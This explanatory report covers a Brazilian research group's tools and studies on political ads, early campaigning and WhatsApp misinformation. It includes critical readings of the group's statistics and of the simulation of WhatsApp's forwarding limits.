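Facebook tightened its rules before Brazil's next elections. Its June 2020 guide, *Anúncios sobre eleições ou política no Brasil*, required political advertisers to confirm their identity and label their ads. Benevenuto wrote that year that Facebook could by then also detect undeclared political ads automatically and add them to the archive. However, *Characterizing Brazilian Political Ads on Facebook*, an analysis of the archive from 2018 to 2021, notes that Facebook doesn't explain how it selects the ads or how far it uses artificial intelligence to do so.

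Even so, the archives let outsiders catch some violations. NetLab's *Irregularities in online political advertising on the day of the first round* identified political ads running on 2 October 2022, when the law forbids all campaigning. For the second round, Laranja (2022), in *Irregularities in online political advertising during the 2nd round*, searched the platforms of Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, for advertisers who no longer had the right to campaign.

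In 2020 Benevenuto complained that Facebook had no legal duty to be open about the ads on its platform. The TSE changed that in February 2024, when it ordered any platform selling political advertising in Brazil to keep a public archive of the ads. Google responded by refusing political ads in Brazil from that May. Meta kept selling them, so in 2026 its Ad Library is probably the main public source. Researchers can search it for ads that campaigns declare, but they still need something like the volunteers' extension or a classifier to find undeclared ones.

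### Campaigning before the campaign

An archive of ads doesn't cover ordinary posts, which are free to publish. Brazilian law forbids asking for votes before the official campaign starts (16 August in 2018), but would-be candidates and their supporters do so on social media. In June 2022, Benevenuto and eight colleagues presented EarlyAd, a system that detects such posts on Twitter as they appear.

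Silva, Araújo and colleagues described its successor in *Campanha Eleitoral Legal* in 2024. The system searches X (formerly Twitter) for phrases suggested by election-monitoring experts, such as "I'm counting on you in these elections". It filters out similar posts that aren't about elections, such as those from reality-show fans asking for votes. A neural network then ranks the remaining posts by how likely they are to be electoral propaganda, and an official marks each one as political, not political or under review.

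The network learned from tweets posted before the campaigns of 2016, 2018 and 2020. Three volunteers labelled the tweets and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.53. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. For the Facebook ads, kappa had been between 0.88 and 0.93, so people evidently find it much harder to decide what counts as campaigning in an ordinary post than in an ad.

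The developers expect the system to improve with use because it periodically retrains on the posts that officials mark as political. But officials mostly see posts that the system has already ranked highly, so they will correct its false alarms more often than its omissions. If only the posts marked as political go back into the training data, the system won't learn even from those corrections.

Another part of the system searches for coordination by linking users who retweeted the same posts, discarding the weaker links and picking out tightly connected groups. Such a group could be an organised campaign or a candidate's keenest fans, who retweet the same things without instructions, so an investigator would have to find out which.

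The Public Prosecutor's Office of Minas Gerais, which helped fund the work, has adopted the system. Silva and Benevenuto present this as the research's main social impact and say that prosecutors and legal staff help refine the classifier. They do not report how many investigations or convictions have resulted from its use.

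## What did his group learn about misinformation on WhatsApp, and who used its tools?

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so nobody outside a conversation can read them, including the company. This means that the crawls Benevenuto had run on YouTube and Twitter don't work there. WhatsApp also shows no count of likes or shares. Each copy of a picture is a separate message, and the person who receives it can't tell how many people have seen it.

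Before the 2018 election, Brazilian fact-checkers mostly relied on readers to send them suspicious messages. They could learn from these what worried their readers, but not how widely a message had spread. Benevenuto's team found another source in public WhatsApp groups, whose administrators post invitation links on the web for anyone to use. Researchers who join these groups receive messages like any other member, so they don't need to break the encryption.

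### How WhatsApp Monitor works

Resende, Melo and colleagues (2019), in *(Mis)Information Dissemination in WhatsApp*, found groups by searching Google, Twitter and Facebook for invitation links that appeared alongside the names of politicians and parties or words associated with extremism. Of the 3,444 links they found, 1,828 still worked. They removed the groups that weren't about politics and joined as many of the rest as their phones could handle. The team had five phones in October 2018, according to Poynter.

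Melo, Benevenuto and colleagues (2021), in *Monitor de WhatsApp*, describe what happens next. A program reads the messages through WhatsApp's browser version and looks for copies of the same item, using a different test for each kind of content:

- **Images:** The program computes a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays the same when two pictures look alike.
- **Audio and video:** It computes a checksum, which changes if even one byte of the file changes. A trimmed or recompressed video therefore counts as a new item, and its ranking will be too low.
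- **Text:** It compares messages using the Jaccard index, J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. If A and B are the sets of words in two messages, J is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both.

The website ranks items within each kind of content by number of shares over a day or a longer period. Users can see how many groups an item appeared in and how many people posted it, and can search the web for other copies of an image. Only approved journalists and researchers get a login. More than 300 people had received one by July 2021, when the system covered over 900 groups.

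A ranking by shares doesn't show journalists which popular images are false, so Reis, Murai and colleagues (2023), in *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify Fake News Stories Shared through Images on WhatsApp*, added a "fakeness score" that moves suspicious images up the list. In their tests, the score reduced the effort needed to find 80% of the false images by up to 40%, compared with how fact-checkers currently choose what to check.

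### Unrepresentative groups and privacy

Resende and colleagues concede that they have no way to find out how well the monitored groups represent WhatsApp, since even the number of groups in Brazil isn't public. Most conversations are private, and the search terms favoured groups of political enthusiasts.

In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) argue that public groups are worth studying because they form the backbone of misinformation campaigns. On this view, campaigners post material in public groups, and members share it in their private chats. But some evidence suggests that material often reaches public groups late. According to *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025), a lot of content reaches tiplines, the numbers where people can send suspicious messages to fact-checkers,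 before it appears in datasets of large public groups.

The sample also makes political comparisons difficult. RioOnWatch's *How WhatsApp Turned Brazil's 2018 Elections Upside-Down* quotes Benevenuto as saying that Bolsonaro dominated the debate in most of 272 groups his team had analysed. This may mean that Bolsonaro's supporters were more active on WhatsApp, or more willing to publish their invitation links.

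The other objection is that members of these groups never agreed to take part in research. Melo and colleagues answer that they don't disclose names or phone numbers, that they restrict access to the website, and that ethics committees at MIT and the Max Planck Institute approved their WhatsApp studies. These safeguards are reasonable for groups that anyone can join, but they don't fully protect people named in messages, who may not be in the group.

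### The truckers' strike and the 2018 election

Resende and colleagues collected messages during a national truck drivers' strike over fuel prices and again during the campaign for the first round of the presidential election:

| | Truckers' strike | Election campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2018 | 21 May to 2 June | 16 August to 7 October |
| Groups | 141 | 364 |
| Users | 5,272 | 18,725 |
| Messages | 121,781 | 789,914 |
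| Images | 11,610 | 110,954 |

The BBC used the strike data in a story suggesting that the truckers had organised through WhatsApp without central leadership, often using voice messages to persuade drivers to join or stay.

For the election, the researchers gave the fact-checking agency Lupa 61 of the most shared images, 47 of which made factual claims. Other fact-checkers had already found 17 of the 47 false and five true, and the remaining 25 were misleading or had no public evidence to support them. Melo and colleagues later wrote that only 10% of the 61 images were true. That percentage is actually five out of 47, and it doesn't mean the other 90% were false.

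The researchers also ran every image through Google's image search to see whether a fact-checking site had labelled it false. This identified 70 images from the campaign but missed 15 of the 17 that fact-checkers at Lupa had already confirmed. Resende and colleagues expected to have caught most of the misinformation, which seems unlikely given those misses.

The two methods together identified 85 false images, which 624 people posted 1,168 times in 157 groups. These posts made up about 1% of all image posts but appeared in more than 40% of the groups.

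In 60% of cases, someone reposted a false image within 100 minutes of the previous post, compared with 40% for the unchecked images. The researchers took this as a sign that misinformation spreads faster. But the false images averaged about 14 posts each, while the unchecked ones averaged fewer than two. Fact-checkers tend to pick popular images, and popular images have shorter gaps between posts whether or not they are true.

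About 35% of the false images appeared in the monitored WhatsApp groups before Google found them on the web, compared with 3% of the unchecked images. So WhatsApp may have been an important source of misinformation for the rest of the web. But Google's dates are approximate, and an image could have circulated in private chats before it reached the monitored groups or the web.

### The New York Times article and WhatsApp's response

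On 17 October 2018, eleven days before the presidential runoff, Benevenuto published an opinion article in *The New York Times* with Cristina Tardáguila, Lupa's director, and the researcher Pablo Ortellado. The Daily Tribune reprinted it as *WhatsApp can stop fake news poisoning Brazilian politics*. They reported on the 50 most shared images from 347 public WhatsApp groups during the first-round campaign. Eight were completely false, 16 were real pictures used out of context or with distorted data, four contained claims without a trustworthy source, and only four were fully true.

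They asked WhatsApp for three temporary changes until the vote:

- Let users forward a message to only five chats at a time, as in India, instead of 20.
- Reduce the number of contacts to whom a user could broadcast a message, which was then 256.
- Limit the size of new groups.

WhatsApp replied that there wasn't enough time. The three disagreed, because the company had started making changes in India within days after rumours there led to lynchings. Benevenuto told Poynter that the measures would be "like putting Brazil in quarantine".

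WhatsApp later reduced the forwarding limit to five worldwide. The article may have added to the pressure to do so, but WhatsApp had already tried the limit in India and also faced demands from governments. Dario Durigan, its head of public policy in Brazil, mentioned the lower limit when describing what the company had done since 2018, according to The Markup, an American news organisation.

### Do forwarding limits work?

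Melo and colleagues tested the limit in a simulation. They built networks from the public groups they had monitored in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and used a model from epidemiology called SEI, which puts each user in one of three states:

- **Susceptible:** The user hasn't received the message.
- **Exposed:** The user has received it in a group but hasn't shared it.
- **Infected:** The user has shared it.

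Each simulation starts with one randomly chosen infected user, who sends the message to a limited number of groups. All members of those groups become exposed, and in each round every exposed user has some probability of sharing the message. The researchers compared limits of five groups, 20 (the earlier forwarding limit) and 256 (the broadcast limit), and varied how likely users were to share.

A message could reach the whole network within about 60 rounds under any of the limits. Lower limits slowed it down, but it isn't clear by how much, because Melo and colleagues report a delay of about tenfold in their results and up to a hundredfold in their conclusions.

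In the model, the limits only delayed the message, partly because infected users never recover or lose interest, so everyone in a connected network eventually shares it, whatever the limit. The researchers therefore also ran a version in which a message dies out after a fixed time. With a limit of five, messages that lasted 100 rounds still reached more than half of the users in all three countries.

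They then used the timing of real posts to convert rounds into minutes. In one version, a message reached 60% of the Indian users within 200 minutes. In Brazil it took about two days to reach half of the users, and in Indonesia more than two weeks to reach 80%. About 80% of real images disappeared from the groups within two days, so a delay could stop many of them from spreading far. A delay would do less against a very viral message, the kind a professional campaign would try to produce. Melo and colleagues suggested that WhatsApp also temporarily stop the spread of suspicious content and of messages from suspicious users, especially during elections.

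The simulation leaves out private chats, where messages could spread further. It also doesn't show how people would respond to a forwarding limit. For example, someone can still reach 50 groups by forwarding the same message ten times.

### False images that kept circulating

A fact-check can only help people who see it, and many WhatsApp users apparently don't. In *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020) looked for images that fact-checkers had debunked in data from 414 Brazilian and 4,250 Indian groups. They compared the date of each post with the date of the first fact-check:

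| | Brazil, 2018 | India, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| False images found | 135 | 205 |
| Total shares | 2,209 | 2,944 |
| Shares after the first fact-check | 40.7% | 82.2% |

One Indian image accounted for 1,089 of the later shares. Without it, the Indian figure falls to 71.7%, still much higher than the Brazilian one. *A Dataset of Fact-Checked Images Shared on WhatsApp* (Reis, Melo and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of these images that the researchers also released for others to study.

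Reis and colleagues proposed that WhatsApp store fingerprints of debunked images on every phone. The app would check each outgoing image against this list before encrypting it, and could then warn the sender or block the message. The recipient's phone would run the same check after decrypting the image, and WhatsApp would never need to see it.

The percentages in the table are the most that such a system could have prevented, assuming it blocked every debunked image immediately. Warnings would probably prevent less, and Reis and colleagues say the evidence is inconclusive on whether warnings might backfire. The system also couldn't catch anything fact-checkers hadn't yet examined.

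The design also creates a privacy problem, because the same software could search for any image added to the list, including one a government wanted to suppress. Reis and colleagues acknowledge that extra software on the phone creates new security risks. They also suggest that Facebook, WhatsApp's owner, could collect statistics on users who repeatedly send debunked images, which would weaken the privacy the design is supposed to protect.

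### Journalists and the electoral court

Melo and colleagues list stories by the BBC, *The Guardian*, *El País* and several Brazilian outlets that used data from WhatsApp Monitor, and say that three fact-checking agencies used it as a source. Comprova, a joint project by Brazilian newsrooms to check election stories, named WhatsApp Monitor as a partner in 2018. Researchers outside UFMG used it to study misinformation about COVID-19 and false stories about public universities.

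Melo and colleagues also say that UFMG was a partner of the TSE in 2018, but the title of the court announcement they cite says only that the court was studying a possible partnership.

The 2022 arrangement is better documented. The TSE's draft cooperation agreement (2022) with Eleições sem Fake covers disinformation about the electoral process and involves no payment between the parties. UFMG would send the court alerts about individual cases, regular reports (ideally every two weeks), and special reports during a crisis or at the court's request. It would also train staff of the TSE and the regional electoral courts to monitor social media.

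The draft gives UFMG "absolute independence" over the content of its alerts and reports, though the court could suggest keywords and topics. UFMG would also report every six months on the results of the court's efforts to improve its own image. The court would choose the search terms for this task, which is different from finding disinformation.

Benevenuto signed the draft on 2 June 2022, but the space for the TSE's signature is blank, so the final terms may differ. The draft also makes the material confidential and bars the court from publishing the alerts and reports without UFMG's consent, which would make it hard for outsiders to judge how useful they were.

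Journalists could publish what they found using the monitor. In August 2022, Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news site, reported on a count that UFMG had made for *Folha de S.Paulo*. Bolsonaro had called on his supporters to rally on 7 September, Brazil's Independence Day. The monitor recorded 4,184 messages mentioning the date in the last week of July, 290% more than in the same period of June. The ten most shared cited Bolsonaro's call and contained false claims about voting machines and material supporting a coup, such as references to military intervention.

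Of the 4,184 messages, 69% were in right-wing groups, 5.1% in left-wing groups and 25.9% in political groups with no clear leaning. These shares depend on how many groups of each kind UFMG was monitoring. Mentions would normally increase as a holiday approaches, so the content of the most popular messages is stronger evidence of a mobilisation than the increase.

### Telegram, a new monitor and recent studies

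In 2022 Benevenuto and five colleagues also presented Telegram Monitor, which follows Brazilian political groups and channels on Telegram. That year Philipe Melo, first author of the forwarding simulation, completed a doctoral thesis, *Activism and Misinformation on WhatsApp*, under Benevenuto.

The group replaced its original WhatsApp system with a new version, which Silva, Kansaon and colleagues presented in *Monitor de WhatsApp 2.0* in October 2024. The new version covers more than 1,200 Brazilian political groups and updates in real time instead of once a day. Journalists can upload a picture to see how often people have shared it in those groups. The system also transcribes speech and can find texts with similar meanings, even when the wording differs. It filters out violent and other sensitive images, and users must sign a form about how they will use the system.

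Two papers from 2026 deal with the harder problem of getting software to recognise misinformation that fact-checkers haven't already identified. For *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)*, Santos, Reis and colleagues (2026), including Benevenuto, used vaccine messages that people had posted in public groups during the pandemic. Four medical professionals labelled 950 of them, and at least three of the four judged 286 to be misinformation. They agreed fairly well (kappa 0.62), but split evenly on 84 messages, which the researchers counted as not misinformation.

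The researchers then compared several classifiers using the F1 score, F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Here P (precision) is the share of flagged messages that really are misinformation, and R (recall) is the share of misinformation that the classifier catches. Macro-F1 averages the scores for misinformation and for other messages. Two very different methods came out almost level:

| Method | Recall for misinformation | Precision for misinformation | Macro-F1 |
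|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier | 70.7% | 71.1% | 0.791 |
| GPT-5.1, a language model given eight examples | 93.5% | 60.7% | 0.786 |

Of 1,000 similar messages, about 300 would be misinformation. GPT-5.1 would catch around 280 of them and wrongly flag about 180 others, while logistic regression would catch around 210 and wrongly flag fewer than 90. GPT-5.1 is therefore better if a person will check every flagged message, but poorly suited to deleting messages automatically. The classifiers often mistook angry political language for misinformation and missed short insinuations.

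In *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (2026), Matos, Lima, Benevenuto and two colleagues tried to find the moments in a video when someone makes a false claim. They transcribed videos of Bolsonaro from his four years as president, divided the transcripts into short segments and matched them to claims that the fact-checking agency Aos Fatos had found false. This gave them 2,355 false segments and about 337,000 others.

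Their best classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.68. The paper lists its recall for false claims as 0.99, probably by mistake. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for false segments and for the others, was 0.69. If the classifier had caught 99% of the false claims, it would have wrongly flagged about 60% of the other segments, and nearly all its alerts would have been false alarms. But the reported precision was 0.43, meaning 43% of its alerts were correct. The figures make sense if 0.99 is the recall for the other segments, in which case the classifier caught about 39% of the false claims.

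Classifiers trained on earlier months also did worse in the second half of 2022, during the presidential campaign. This is a serious weakness in a tool for elections, because campaigns produce new false claims when fact-checkers have the least time to label examples. However, classifiers trained on Bolsonaro's speech reached a macro-F1 of 0.71 on 77 videos in which voters alleged electoral fraud, so what they had learned was not limited to his way of speaking.
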